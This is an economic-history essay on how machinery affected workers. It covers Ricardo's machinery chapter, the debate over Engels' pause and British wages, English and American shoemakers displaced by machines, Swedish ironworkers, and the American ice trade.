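In an ordinary year the workers produce £15,000 of necessities. The owner consumes £2,000 and has £13,000 left to pay them again. In the year the machine is built, half of the workers produce £7,500 of necessities and the other half build the machine, which is also worth £7,500. The owner is no poorer, because his buildings and tools, the machine and the necessities are together worth £22,000, his original capital plus the usual profit. But after he consumes his £2,000, only £5,500 of necessities remain for wages, enough to employ 42 of every 100 workers at the old wage.

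The smaller workforce, with the machine, then produces £7,500 a year. This covers £5,500 in wages and leaves £2,000 in profit. Gross produce has halved, but net produce is unchanged, so the owner has no reason to go back. Ricardo concluded that workers who thought machinery often harmed them were not prejudiced or mistaken.

Ricardo heavily qualified his claim that machinery could harm workers. If a machine raised output enough to keep gross produce from falling, every class would gain. Even if gross produce fell at first, cheaper goods would let owners save more, and their savings would in time employ as many people as before. He had assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but real machines arrive gradually, and owners mostly pay for them from new savings rather than the existing wage fund. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would move abroad and then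 employ nobody at home.

According to Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, these messages were so mixed that readers drew opposite conclusions from the chapter. Thomas Malthus and the Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch thought it supported workers' opposition to machines, while John Stuart Mill thought it answered that opposition.

### The replies to Ricardo

McCulloch was furious, with some reason. Ricardo had talked him into the optimistic view only a year earlier, and he had just defended it in print. Ishii (2018), in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, follows their letters of June 1821. McCulloch argued that employers install a machine only if it makes goods more cheaply, and that cheaper goods benefit everyone. He thought total output could not fall without prices rising, so Ricardo's example could describe only a monopolist. Ricardo answered that low prices are no use to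 people who have lost the wages they would have spent.

McCulloch later added that nobody would invest in a machine, and risk a change in fashion, for the same profit as before. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it does little to weaken the argument. If the machine raises annual profit from £2,000 to £2,500, the owner has a good reason to build it, yet output is only £8,000 and the wage fund is still £5,500.

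In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), the economist Nassau Senior allowed that machinery could lower general wages, but only in two exceptional cases. The first was Ricardo's, in which people build machines when they would otherwise have produced goods for workers. In the second, a machine uses up more of the workers' goods than it produces. Ricardo had given a similar example, of a farmer who replaces men with horses and feeds the horses on what the men used to eat.

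The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell later raised a more serious objection, that lower wages would bring the dismissed workers back into employment, so total output would not fall. Ricardo had used much the same reasoning in a letter of March 1820, writing that if one steam engine lowered the price of labour, other employers would have no reason to buy another. The twentieth-century American economist Paul Samuelson defended the 1821 chapter, arguing that its result was compatible with an efficient market.

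The handloom weavers fit Wicksell's account better than Ricardo's example. Falling pay kept hand looms competitive, and there were as many handloom weavers in 1831 as in 1820. They kept their work by accepting less than half of a building labourer's pay.

### Whether the weavers changed Ricardo's mind

Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced Ricardo. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on the Poor Laws. That August, many weavers were at a large meeting for political reform in Manchester when troops broke it up, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Ricardo had read and rejected a similar argument about machinery by the writer John Barton in 1817, which suggests to them that events, more than theory, later changed his mind. They acknowledge that nobody has found the moment when this happened.

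The written evidence favours argument over events as the reason Ricardo changed his mind about machinery. Piero Sraffa, who edited Ricardo's works, traces the change in his *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy*. Ricardo was still defending machinery in March 1820. That autumn he wrote notes on a new book by Malthus, which quoted Barton, and in them he began to distinguish capital that pays wages from capital tied up in machines. He apparently had not reached his final view by late November, but Malthus had heard about it by March 1821. The diarist John Mallet recorded that Ricardo attributed his rethinking to an objection Mallet had raised over dinner. Ricardo therefore came across Barton's argument again around the time his view was changing, which weakens the case for events.

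Ricardo's chapter does not mention the handloom weavers, and its example, in which workers lose their jobs all at once, does not match their situation. In 1820 there were more weavers than ever, but they were suffering from low pay. Their protests may have made the question feel urgent to Ricardo, but no surviving letter or note shows that they changed his answer.

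## British wages and productivity, 1770 to 1870

Most British workers were neither hand spinners nor handloom weavers, and the machines made some of what they bought cheaper. How soon their pay rose shows whether most workers gained while a few trades suffered, or almost everyone had to wait. Historians have argued about this since the 1840s. According to Econlib, an online economics library, they now disagree mainly about when living standards improved. Pessimists see no marked improvement until the 1840s or 1850s, while most optimists date it to the 1810s or 1820s, or earlier.

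### Allen's two stages

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, finds that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between about 1780 and 1840, but real wages (money wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the first period Engels' pause after Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners.

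The pause was worst between 1800 and 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year and real wages did not grow. Over the next 30 years wages grew by 0.86 per cent a year, still more slowly than output per worker, which grew by 1.12 per cent. Wages began to grow faster than output per worker only after 1860.

If output per worker rises and wages do not, the extra income goes to people other than the workers. On Allen's figures, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth. The share going to profits rose from 20 per cent to more than 40, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20.

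### How high profits could lead to higher wages

Allen explains both stages by a shortage of capital that high profits eventually ended. In his model, new techniques make each worker more effective, which is much like adding workers. The larger effective workforce needs more machines and buildings, and also more houses and streets as industry draws people into towns. Employers could not easily manage with less capital. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2 in 1810, which means that when capital became 10 per cent more expensive relative to labour, employers used only about 2 per cent less of it per worker. So when productivity growth sped up after 1800, capital became scarce, its owners earned more and wages stalled.

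Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen assumes that all saving came from capitalists and landowners. He estimates that capitalists saved a larger part of their income:

saving as a share of national income = 0.196 × profits' share + 0.138 × land rents' share

Allen estimates that profits rose from 25.9 per cent of national income in 1800 to 38.5 per cent in 1840, while rents fell from 18.3 to 12.5 per cent. These shares imply that saving rose from 7.6 to 9.3 per cent of national income. The extra saving paid for extra capital, and by mid-century capital was growing as fast as the effective workforce, so wages could rise with productivity. In 1821 Ricardo had allowed for a similar recovery through owners' savings.

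Allen also ran the model without some of the historical changes. Without population growth, the pause in wage growth disappears, because the country no longer has to equip so many new workers. Without faster productivity growth, there is no economic growth and no shift towards profits. But population growth alone cannot have caused the pause, since population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages kept up with productivity.

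Allen's model reproduces the date at which wages began to catch up, although he did not build that date into it. But he assumed that labour's share fell from 68 per cent in 1770 to 58 per cent in 1860, and he derived the low elasticity of substitution from that fall. If labour's share did not fall, there is much less reason to believe in the capital shortage.

### The rival wage series

Allen's figure of 12 per cent comes from a series that the economic historian Charles Feinstein published in 1998. Feinstein also adjusted earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. He concluded that working-class living standards rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

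Optimists estimated much larger wage gains. Lindert and Williamson (1983), in *English Workers' Living Standards during the Industrial Revolution*, found that real wages stagnated for decades and then nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, used building workers' wages and found no lasting rise before 1800. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, reports that a later series by Clark rose by 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840, almost four times as much as Feinstein's. Clark also thinks that output grew slowly, and if he is right about both wages and output, workers were the main winners from industrialisation.

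Feinstein and Clark disagree largely because they measure prices differently. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen compared the sources behind their two price indices and judged that Clark had improved some parts and made many others worse. He then built a third index from the best parts of both. It was much closer to Feinstein's, and wages adjusted by it rose by 18 per cent in real terms between 1780 and 1840.

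Allen rejects Clark's output figures as well. Clark based his estimate of rents around 1800 on new leases, but during the wartime inflation new tenants paid more than most existing ones. His figures therefore overstate national income in 1801 and understate later growth. Using Clark's wage figures, Allen still finds a pause, though a milder one.

Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, question a different step, the estimate of a worker's annual income. Many earlier researchers multiplied a daily wage by 250 days, with little evidence of how many days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf instead collected 6,800 payments made over six centuries to unskilled men hired by the year. They added the value of board and lodging, then divided the total by the cost of keeping one adult in food, clothing, fuel and housing for a year.

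On this measure, a man's income could support 2.89 adults in the 1780s and 3.83 in the 1840s, a rise of a third. The figure was still only 2.94 in the 1810s, then rose to 3.62 in the 1820s. The later figures are the least reliable, because Humphries and Weisdorf had only 38 payments for the 1830s and 20 for the 1840s.

Some of this extra income came from extra work. To earn as much as a man hired by the year, a farm labourer paid by the day would have had to work about 305 days a year in the 1780s and 353 in the 1840s. Real daily pay therefore rose by only about 14 per cent, close to the pessimists' figures. The figure of 353 days is probably too high, because it would have left hardly any Sundays free. Men hired by the year may have earned more than day labourers by then, or the 20 payments may be untypical.

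### Consumption wages and product wages

The answer to the dispute over labour's share depends on which prices a researcher uses to adjust wages. The consumption wage is the money wage divided by the prices of what workers buy, so it measures how well they can live. The product wage is the money wage divided by the prices of what the economy produces. It is the right measure for studying how national income is divided, because employers pay wages out of what they sell.

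In an invented economy, cloth makes up half of the value of output, and food and housing make up the other half. Workers spend 80 per cent of their wages on food and rent and 20 per cent on cloth. Food and rent then rise by 20 per cent while cloth falls by 20 per cent:

price of what the economy produces: 0.5 × 1.20 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 1.00

price of what workers buy: 0.8 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 1.12

If money wages rise by 12 per cent, the product wage rises by 12 per cent and the consumption wage does not rise. If output per worker has also risen by 12 per cent, workers receive the same share of national income as before but can buy no more with their wages.

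British cotton cloth became much cheaper, and manufacturers exported a great deal of it. Crafts cites figures showing that a given quantity of British exports bought 44 per cent less in imports in 1840 than in 1801. Foreign customers therefore received part of the gain from the new machines.

When Allen wrote in 2009, nobody had annual estimates of the prices of everything Britain produced. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published such estimates in 2015, and Crafts used them to calculate product wages. For consumption wages, he used the series that Allen had already revised. In this table, the first three columns are indexes with 1770 set at 100, and labour's share is a percentage of national income.

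| Year | Output per worker | Consumption wage | Product wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.0 |
| 1790 | 104.2 | 109.3 | 97.6 | 57.1 |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 55.8 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 59.0 |
| 1830 | 124.7 | 114.3 | 124.3 | 60.7 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 59.2 |
| 1850 | 154.3 | 148.9 | 165.3 | 65.3 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 60.2 |

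By 1840 the product wage had risen nearly as much as output per worker, so labour's share of national income was close to its 1770 level. Allen had put labour's share in 1840 at 49 per cent. Crafts finds a dip only in the late eighteenth century, and thinks the term "Engels' pause", if it describes labour's share at all, applies to that period. Between 1770 and 1860 profits grew from about 17 to 31 per cent of national income while land rents shrank from about 22 per cent to less than 9, so industrialists gained mostly at the expense of landlords.

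Allen had partly anticipated this objection. He repeated his calculation at each year's prices, which avoids having to choose a price index, and still found that labour's share fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But Crafts has the stronger case on labour's share. Allen's result depends on older estimates of national income, and Crafts also points to a later study by Allen himself, based on tables from the period of social classes and their incomes, which puts labour's share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846.

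Crafts's objection does much less to shorten the estimated wait for higher wages. In the table, consumption wages rise by 14 per cent in the 60 years to 1830, and by 2 per cent between 1790 and 1820. They then rise by 30 per cent in 20 years. Although landlords, not labourers, had paid for the rise in profits, that did not help a family whose wages bought no more bread in 1820 than in 1790.

Crafts does change the main explanation for the wait, which becomes slow productivity growth. Correcting the arithmetic in Allen's method reduces the estimated rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 from 46 per cent to 39, and the newer data give almost the same figure. In the 60 years after 1770, output per worker grew by slightly less than 0.4 per cent a year. If consumption wages had fully kept up, workers in 1830 would have been only 9 per cent better off than they were, and their total gain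 over those two generations would have been a quarter.

Famous inventions had so little effect because they reached so few workers. Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 per cent of the workforce even in 1851, and farming and most services had changed little. Crafts estimates that steam power added 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, about a century after James Watt patented his improved engine. Early steam engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places.

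### Population, war and the price of food

Of the forces outside industry, population growth held wages down the most. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13 per cent a year, three times as fast as earlier in the century. Economists who have modelled earlier centuries estimate that wages could hold steady only if the population grew by less than about 0.5 per cent a year. From this Crafts calculates that by 1820 Britain had 35 per cent more people than its old economy could have supported at constant wages, enough to cut real wages in that economy by about 25 per cent. Consumption wages instead rose by 12 per cent.

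By that standard the early Industrial Revolution was a success, since it kept a much larger population from becoming poorer. But the comparison assumes that the population would have grown just as fast without the new industries. If work in mills and at the loom let people marry younger and have more children, the new industries caused some of the population growth that they are credited with supporting.

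Britain was also at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815. UMass Dartmouth's *The Standard of Living Debate and the British Industrial Revolution* (2016) reproduces Lindert and Williamson's price index, which rose by 72.5 per cent between 1788–92 and 1809–15. Money wages had to rise by nearly three-quarters over that period to keep up with prices. The index then fell by 27 per cent over the next decade or so and by a further 26 per cent by the late 1840s.

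Bad harvests caused sharp but short losses. In Humphries and Weisdorf's yearly figures, a man's income could keep 2.43 adults in 1801, after a run of poor harvests, and 3.23 in 1802, when food was cheaper and Britain had made a brief peace. The figures use average money wages for each decade, so the whole jump comes from prices. Swings of this size could ruin a family for a year, but they cannot explain a pause that lasted decades. War is a better explanation for the flat years before 1815 than for the 1820s, when Britain was at peace and consumption wages in Crafts's table still rose by only 2 per cent.

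The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports until Parliament repealed them in 1846, kept bread expensive. Consumption wages rose by 17 per cent in the 1840s, which fits the view that the laws had held wages down. But consumption wages had already risen by 11 per cent in the 1830s, while the laws were in force, so the tariffs probably delayed the gains rather than preventing them.

Allen sets war, harvests and tariffs aside because his model fits the record without them. This is not a strong reason, because he chose the model's rate of technical progress to match actual output, and a model fitted this way can follow the record closely while omitting a real cause.

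### The case for optimism

In 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, published *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, which objects to commentators who use Engels' pause as a warning about artificial intelligence. The paper argues that wages did not take 50 years to rise, that labour's share of income changed little, and that productivity grew too slowly for anyone to gain much.

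On the available evidence, ITIF is right about labour's share. It is also right that older accounts exaggerated productivity growth and that steam had few uses early on. One of its productivity figures appears to be a slip, though this does not affect its argument. ITIF says labour productivity growth reached about 0.8 per cent a year by 1860. Its figures match those in an earlier commentary (ITIF 2020), which cited Crafts as the source. But Crafts gives 0.92 per cent for 1830 to 1860, and uses 0.8 as the upper estimate for growth in total factor productivity, which measures output against capital and land as well as labour.

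The series do not support ITIF's claim about 50 years. ITIF cites an article that found large material gains after 1820, but 1820 was already 50 years after Arkwright patented his water frame. The consumption wages that Crafts uses had risen 12 per cent by then, mostly before 1790. Incomes in Humphries and Weisdorf's series barely moved between the 1780s and the 1810s. Only Clark's series gives much support to an earlier rise, and Allen criticised Clark's price index more than any other part of his work. The wait is shorter, at 20 to 40 years, if it is counted from 1800, when the new industries first became large enough to affect the whole economy.

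Owners of capital captured some of the new output, although ITIF also writes that there was too little for either workers or owners to capture. On Crafts's figures, inflation-adjusted total profits per worker more than doubled between 1770 and 1840. The debt from the Napoleonic Wars, which ITIF lists among the burdens on the economy, also does little to support its argument. The debt moved income from poorer people to richer ones, because the interest went mainly to well-off British lenders and much of the tax that paid for it fell on ordinary goods.

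Allen coined the term "Engels' pause" more than a century after Engels died, so ITIF is wrong to suggest that readers should distrust it because Engels used it. The evidence for the pause comes from wage and price records that have nothing to do with Engels's politics.

### Why the average cannot answer for displaced workers

The national average wage can rise while displaced workers are ruined. If all workers started on the same pay, and 4 per cent of them (roughly the handloom weavers' share of the workforce in 1820) lost half of it while the rest gained 5 per cent, average pay would still rise by nearly 3 per cent. The weavers' actual earnings fell by much more than half from their peak.

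Crafts accepts that mechanisation devastated some workers even though labour's share held up. His other example is the farm labourers who threshed grain by hand in winter. Threshing machines took that work away, and the labourers smashed many of the machines in the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832. New kinds of work appeared over roughly the same period, which Acemoglu and Restrepo would call a reinstatement effect. The lower middle class grew from 253,000 families in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6 to 15.4 per cent of all families. These totals do not identify the people who moved up, so the new posts may have gone to weavers' children or to people from other backgrounds.

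Averages of men's pay also leave out the women who lost their spinning work. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that a couple with three children needed 3.25 times as much as a single adult. An unskilled man earned less than that before the nineteenth century, so most families relied on other earnings too. If a wife and children brought in a quarter of a family's income in the 1780s, the family had enough to support 3.85 adults. By the 1840s the man alone earned enough to support 3.83. A family that had lost its spinning income and found nothing to replace it was therefore no better off after 60 years, although the man's real income had risen by a third.

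## Shoemakers and ironworkers in the later nineteenth century

Historians can learn much more about displaced shoemakers than about hand spinners, because machines reached shoemaking in the 1850s and 1860s, when British and American census-takers were recording names and occupations. One study finds that machines eliminated about 152,000 artisan jobs in England, yet few existing bootmakers had to give up their trade. Another finds, by contrast, that American shoemakers who faced the most competition from machines left the trade in larger numbers than other craftsmen, and that they and their sons ended up poorer.

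A shoemaker cut the leather, sewed the pieces of the upper together, stretched the upper over a foot-shaped mould called a last, attached the sole and finished the shoe. Inventors mechanised these steps one at a time. In the 1850s the sewing machine sped up work on the uppers, which left lasting and sole-sewing as the slowest steps. A machine for sewing soles followed within a few years.

### English bootmakers, 1851 to 1911

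England had about 220,000 bootmakers in 1851, roughly one worker in thirty, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics. In 1911 it still had about 213,000. Judging by these totals alone, the machines made little difference.

The economic historian Hillary Vipond uncovered the change from people's own descriptions of their work. The census office received hundreds of thousands of different descriptions in 1851, according to Vipond (2022), *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*. Its clerks could not analyse them in such detail, so they sorted them into about 800 industries and gave all bootmakers the same code. Researchers later digitised the original wording, and Vipond used it to assign each person to a "task". A "boot and shoe binder" became a binder, and a "boot & shoe rivetter" became a riveter. Some entries are less informative. Vipond classed a master with 13 employees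 as a "maker", a word that could also describe a man working alone.

Vipond (2020), in *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain*, applied this method to 1.16 million bootmakers, about 90 per cent of those in the English censuses from 1851 to 1911. The steepest declines were among binders, who sewed uppers by hand, and cordwainers, the traditional shoemakers. Organised workers kept the sewing machine out of England in 1855, but employers were using it by 1858. Nearly every county then lost 90 per cent of its binders, while a new and mostly female occupation, the sewing machinist, appeared in the census. Vipond thinks no single machine replaced the cordwainers, who were mostly men. Their numbers probably fell as employers divided the work among specialists.

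Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) quotes the abstract of a later paper in which Vipond estimates that 152,000 artisan jobs were lost and 144,000 new jobs were created. The new workers included machinists, riveters and machine operators, and the foremen and clerks who ran larger firms.

Most of the new jobs were a long way from the old ones. Binders and cordwainers had worked all over England, but Northamptonshire and Leicestershire gained nearly half the jobs in the new occupations. Each county added more than 30,000 bootmakers while the national total fell slightly, so the rest of the country must have lost more than 60,000. A binder in Cornwall who wanted to become a sewing machinist would probably have had to move across the country.

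### How a trade can shrink without dismissals

Vipond concludes that machines rarely displaced the bootmakers who were already at work. The number of artisans fell because young men stopped joining them.

This could happen because the change was slow. Losing 152,000 of 220,000 jobs over 60 years is a decline of about 2 per cent a year. If men stay in a trade for 40 years, about 2.5 per cent of them retire each year, so the trade could have shrunk at that pace with no dismissals and still taken on a few apprentices. If the same jobs had disappeared in ten years, retirement would have accounted for only about a third of the loss, and the rest would have required men to leave early.

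Vipond had interpreted the decline differently in 2020. Her preliminary results suggested that about 30,000 women had suffered technological unemployment and 110,000 men had been displaced. The total is close to the later count of lost jobs, but a fall in the number of cordwainers between two censuses does not show that any particular cordwainer had to leave the trade.

The explanation is less convincing for the binders, because the abstract attributes the decline to young men and the binders' work disappeared faster than the cordwainers'. In 2020 Vipond left open whether binders had retrained or moved to the factory towns. If many of them lost their work in mid-career, women in England fared worse than the overall conclusion suggests.

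Bootmakers could also have stayed in their trade but lost much of their income, as many handloom weavers had. Because the British census did not record earnings, Vipond's evidence is good on whether men left bootmaking but weak on whether they were fully reabsorbed.

### American shoemakers and the McKay stitcher

In 1860 the United States had more than 130,000 shoemakers, about 2 per cent of its workers, and most counties had some. Cockriel (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States*, examines what happened to them after factories began in 1861 to use the McKay stitcher, a machine that sewed soles to uppers. Lyman Blake had designed it in 1858 and sold the patent the next year to a businessman, Gordon McKay, for $70,000. A less skilled worker with the machine could sew soles 60 times as fast as a shoemaker could by hand, but this cut the total time needed to make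 a shoe by only a quarter to a half.

McKay leased the machines instead of selling them, and collected a royalty of one to three cents on the shoes made with them. By 1870 about 700 were in use in just 15 counties, more than half of them in Massachusetts. A year later they produced 40 per cent of American-made shoes. In Massachusetts, output rose by 93 per cent during the 1860s and factory prices fell by 37 per cent, but employment fell by 25 per cent because each worker was producing about 2.6 times as much as before.

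Nationally, the manufacturing census showed employment in the industry falling from 123,000 in 1860 to 87,000 in 1870, then recovering to 115,000 by 1880. But it left out shops that sold less than $500 of goods a year. The population census, which included small shops and repairers, listed about 166,000 people in the industry in 1870, up from about 150,000 in 1860, a number implied by Cockriel's figures for managers.

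To find out what happened to individuals, Cockriel used linked censuses to follow 30,126 shoemakers from 1860 to 1870 and 1880. He measured how exposed each county was to competition from machine-made shoes:

exposure = sum, over all other counties, of (McKay stitchers there × shipping cost^−θ)

A shipping cost of 1.1 means that transport adds a tenth to the cost of the shoes. The exponent θ determines how quickly trade falls as shipping becomes more expensive. When θ is 8, one of the values Cockriel tried, a machine has less than half the weight at a shipping cost of 1.1 that it would have if shipping were free. Exposure was highest in New England and close to zero in most of Iowa.

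New England differed from Iowa in many other ways, so Cockriel also compared shoemakers with carpenters, tailors and other craftsmen in the same counties. Suppose that over ten years 70 of every 100 shoemakers and 52 of every 100 other craftsmen change occupation in an exposed county, while 54 and 51 do so in a remote one. The estimated effect of the machine is

(70 − 52) − (54 − 51) = 15 extra shoemakers leaving out of every 100

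Cockriel calls this a triple difference because it compares changes over time, between occupations and between counties.

By 1870 about 54 per cent of shoemakers in the least exposed counties had left the trade, compared with almost 70 per cent in the most exposed. The rate was high even in the least exposed counties because Americans often changed occupation at the time, and probably also because some census records were linked to the wrong person. Such errors should affect the other craftsmen too, so much of the error should cancel out when the two groups are compared.

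Many of the men who left took jobs in the factories that had undercut them. In the 15 counties with McKay stitchers, about 19 per cent of the 1860 shoemakers worked in shoe factories in 1870, compared with 5 per cent elsewhere. By 1880 the 19 per cent had fallen to 15. The factories paid less than traditional shoemaking and mostly employed younger people. Shoemakers in more exposed counties were also more likely to become labourers or farmers and less likely to work in any skilled craft, but they were no more likely to move over 100 miles away.

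Shoemakers from the most exposed counties ended up in occupations that paid 2.5 to 4.5 per cent less than those of shoemakers from the least exposed counties. That is an average that includes men who stayed in the trade and men who would have left anyway. If the whole loss fell on the roughly 15 in every 100 who left because of the machine, each of them would have taken a pay cut of about 17 to 30 per cent.

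The American census of 1870 also asked people about their property, which is a more direct measure of hardship than occupation. Among men who reported property, the most exposed shoemakers had about 15 per cent less than they would have had in the least exposed counties. Cockriel equates this loss to 1.3 years of a shoemaker's wages. The estimate covers fewer than two-fifths of the men in the sample, because census-takers recorded only property worth more than $100. It therefore omits the poorest shoemakers, and the most exposed shoemakers were less likely to report any property.

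The main doubt about these results is whether the McKay stitcher caused all of the extra departures. Shoemakers in the exposed counties had already been leaving faster in the 1850s, as Massachusetts masters divided the work into separate tasks and adopted sewing machines. When Cockriel leaves Massachusetts out, the earlier trend disappears and the effect on departures falls by about a third, from 7.6 to 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. The effect on property does not change. Leaving out the South, where the Civil War did the most damage, makes little difference. The machine probably harmed existing shoemakers, though the estimated effect on departures may be somewhat too large.

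### The shoemakers' sons

Among sons who lived with shoemaker fathers in 1850 and reported an occupation ten years later, 29 per cent were shoemakers. For those who lived with shoemaker fathers in 1860, the figure was 12 per cent. Among the sons of other craftsmen, the share who followed their fathers fell much less, from 21 to 17 per cent. The American shoemaking trade was therefore also attracting fewer entrants, and by 1900 this was happening almost as much in remote counties as in exposed ones.

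These young men did worse even though they avoided a declining trade. In 1880 and 1900, the sons of the most exposed shoemakers worked in occupations that paid up to 7.6 per cent less than those of comparable sons in the least exposed counties. They were more likely to be labourers and less likely to be managers. In 1880 they were also about three percentage points less likely to be full-time students, against an average of 14 per cent for other craftsmen's children. Factory jobs may have drawn some of them out of school, but the same gap appears in counties without McKay stitchers, so their fathers' falling incomes probably mattered too.

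The machine created few skilled jobs for them. In 1870 shoe manufacturers employed 26 machinists, and the firm that made and repaired the stitchers employed another 58. Cockriel found no shoemaker's son in any of these jobs.

Many of the new factory jobs went to people from poorer families. In the counties that adopted the stitcher, the fathers of those who entered the industry by 1860 typically owned 40 per cent more property than other workers' fathers. The fathers of those who entered by 1870 owned a third less than other workers' fathers, and the fathers of those who entered by 1880 owned half as much. A factory job may have been a step up for these poorer families, though it was a step down for a shoemaker's son. Cockriel does not measure how much the poorer families gained.

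He estimates what shoemakers and their sons lost by treating a man's decision to leave the trade as evidence of how little it was now worth to him. By this estimate, existing shoemakers lost $37 million and their children $28 million, compared with about $95 million saved in making shoes. The losses are measured relative to those in the least exposed counties, so they leave out any harm common to shoemakers everywhere. The savings figure depends on Blake's claim that his machine saved 18 cents a shoe, which he made when he was applying to extend his patent and had good reason to overstate the savings.

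### Why the two verdicts on incumbents differ

England had the same machine, so technology alone cannot explain the difference. British History Online's *The City of Leicester* reports that a Leicester firm is said to have introduced Blake's sole-sewing machine in about 1858 and that English manufacturers also leased it. Workers in the older shoemaking centres opposed the new methods, and some went on strike.

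Vipond's explanation is that adoption was slow and demand for the artisans' work persisted. She told Platypus Economics that the change was slow enough for older workers to finish their careers. The American machine spread quickly, partly because the Union army needed so many shoes during the Civil War. Ten years after its first use in production it had two-fifths of the market, so there was much less time for the workforce to shrink through retirement instead of dismissals.

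Continuing demand for handmade shoes and repairs could keep an older shoemaker in work in either country, since cheap factory shoes still wore out. But the American census still counted a man as a shoemaker if he had stopped making shoes and only mended them, and an English bootmaker could also have kept his title while his work changed. So some men who appear to have escaped displacement may have been living on repairs that paid less than their old trade.

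Distance from the factories is a less promising explanation. High shipping costs protected a shoemaker in Iowa from Massachusetts competition, but hardly any English village was as far from Northampton as Iowa is from Boston. If distance had decided the outcome, English bootmakers should have fared worse than American ones. The one advantage of living near a factory was the chance of a job there, but most English artisans lived outside the two counties that gained the most factory work.

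The two findings are also closer than they sound. In a county one standard deviation above the least exposed, the McKay stitcher pushed about eight extra shoemakers in every 100 out of the trade within ten years. A historian looking at the ages of bootmakers in successive censuses might reasonably call that rare. It stands out in Cockriel's study because he compares exposed shoemakers with unexposed ones and with other craftsmen, and because he has data on their property. Without similar evidence on English bootmakers' incomes, Vipond's finding cannot rule out losses like those Cockriel found.

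Speed is still the most likely reason for any real difference that remains, because it explains how a trade could lose two-thirds of its jobs while most of its members stayed. But neither historian applied the same method to both countries, so this is an inference from two separate studies.

### Swedish ironworkers

American shoemakers mostly adjusted close to home, while displaced Swedish ironworkers were more willing to move, or had less choice. *The Effects of Worker Displacement During the Industrial Revolution* (Bengtsson, van Maarseveen and Poignant, 2022) combines linked censuses with archival records of the nineteenth-century iron industry to compare ironworkers displaced by the industry's transformation with those who were not. The displaced men were more likely to leave the industry and to migrate within Sweden, and ended up in occupations that paid around 10 per cent less.

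The Swedish loss of 10 per cent is larger than the gap in occupational pay that Cockriel found, but it describes men who were displaced, while Cockriel's American figure averages over all the shoemakers in a county, including those who kept their trade.

Bengtsson and colleagues conclude that moving to another region did much to reduce the harm to displaced ironworkers. Many Swedish ironworks stood in small rural communities with few other employers, which may be why so many men moved, whereas a shoemaker could try mending shoes or labouring without leaving his county. But the men who moved may have been younger or more capable than those who stayed, in which case they would have done better anyway. The estimate also leaves out any displaced ironworkers among the more than a million Swedes who emigrated in the decades around 1900, most of them to the United States.

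## Ice cutters and icemen

Until the early twentieth century, workers in the American ice trade cut ice from frozen rivers and lakes each winter, and icemen delivered it to homes. Ice factories had taken most of the cutters' work by the mid-1920s, but the icemen switched to delivering factory ice. They began to lose customers around 1930, when households started buying electric refrigerators in large numbers. One economist has used linked censuses to follow some of the icemen through the 1930s. No study appears to follow individual cutters after their trade collapsed.

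### From pond to icebox

In 1806 the Boston merchant Frederic Tudor shipped ice to Martinique, where it soon melted because nobody had built an ice house there. According to Boston University's *Tracing the History of New England's Ice Trade*, his business became profitable only after an employee, Nathaniel Wyeth, introduced horse-drawn ploughs and cutters. In 1847 Boston exported almost 75,000 tons of ice.

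New York City later got much of its ice from the Hudson River. *Towards An Archaeology of the Hudson River Ice Harvesting Industry* (Harris and Pickman, 2000) describes how crews harvested it. In late January or February they scraped the snow off the river, scored the ice into a grid with horse-drawn markers, and deepened the grooves until they could saw the blocks apart. They floated rafts of blocks along a channel to the shore, where a steam-powered elevator lifted them into an ice house three or four storeys high. Sawdust or hay kept the ice frozen until barges took it downriver in the warmer months. By the 1880s about 135 ice houses were supplying the city, which used some 2.5 million tons a year.

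In town, the iceman collected blocks from an ice house or factory and drove them along a set route. Haustein (2025) explains in *Melting Opportunities* that households either ordered ice for fixed days or put a card in the window when they needed some. The iceman carried the block indoors and put it in the icebox, a cabinet with one compartment for ice and another for food. The ice melted as it cooled the food, so the household soon needed another block. Most icemen worked for delivery companies, but many ran their own businesses. Dealers often sold coal in winter, when people bought less ice.

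### Why the ice factories spared the icemen

American firms began selling machine-made ice in the 1860s, mainly in the South, where natural ice was scarce. According to an article in the archive Utah Digital Newspapers, the census of about 1870 found only four ice plants in the country, all in southern states, but by 1900 there were more plants and about half were outside the South. Machine-made ice was still expensive, and northern customers distrusted it. Larger and more efficient machines arrived after 1910. Chicago Public Library's *Ice, Continued* reports that natural ice made up 82 per cent of the city's supply in 1911 and 10 per cent in 1922.

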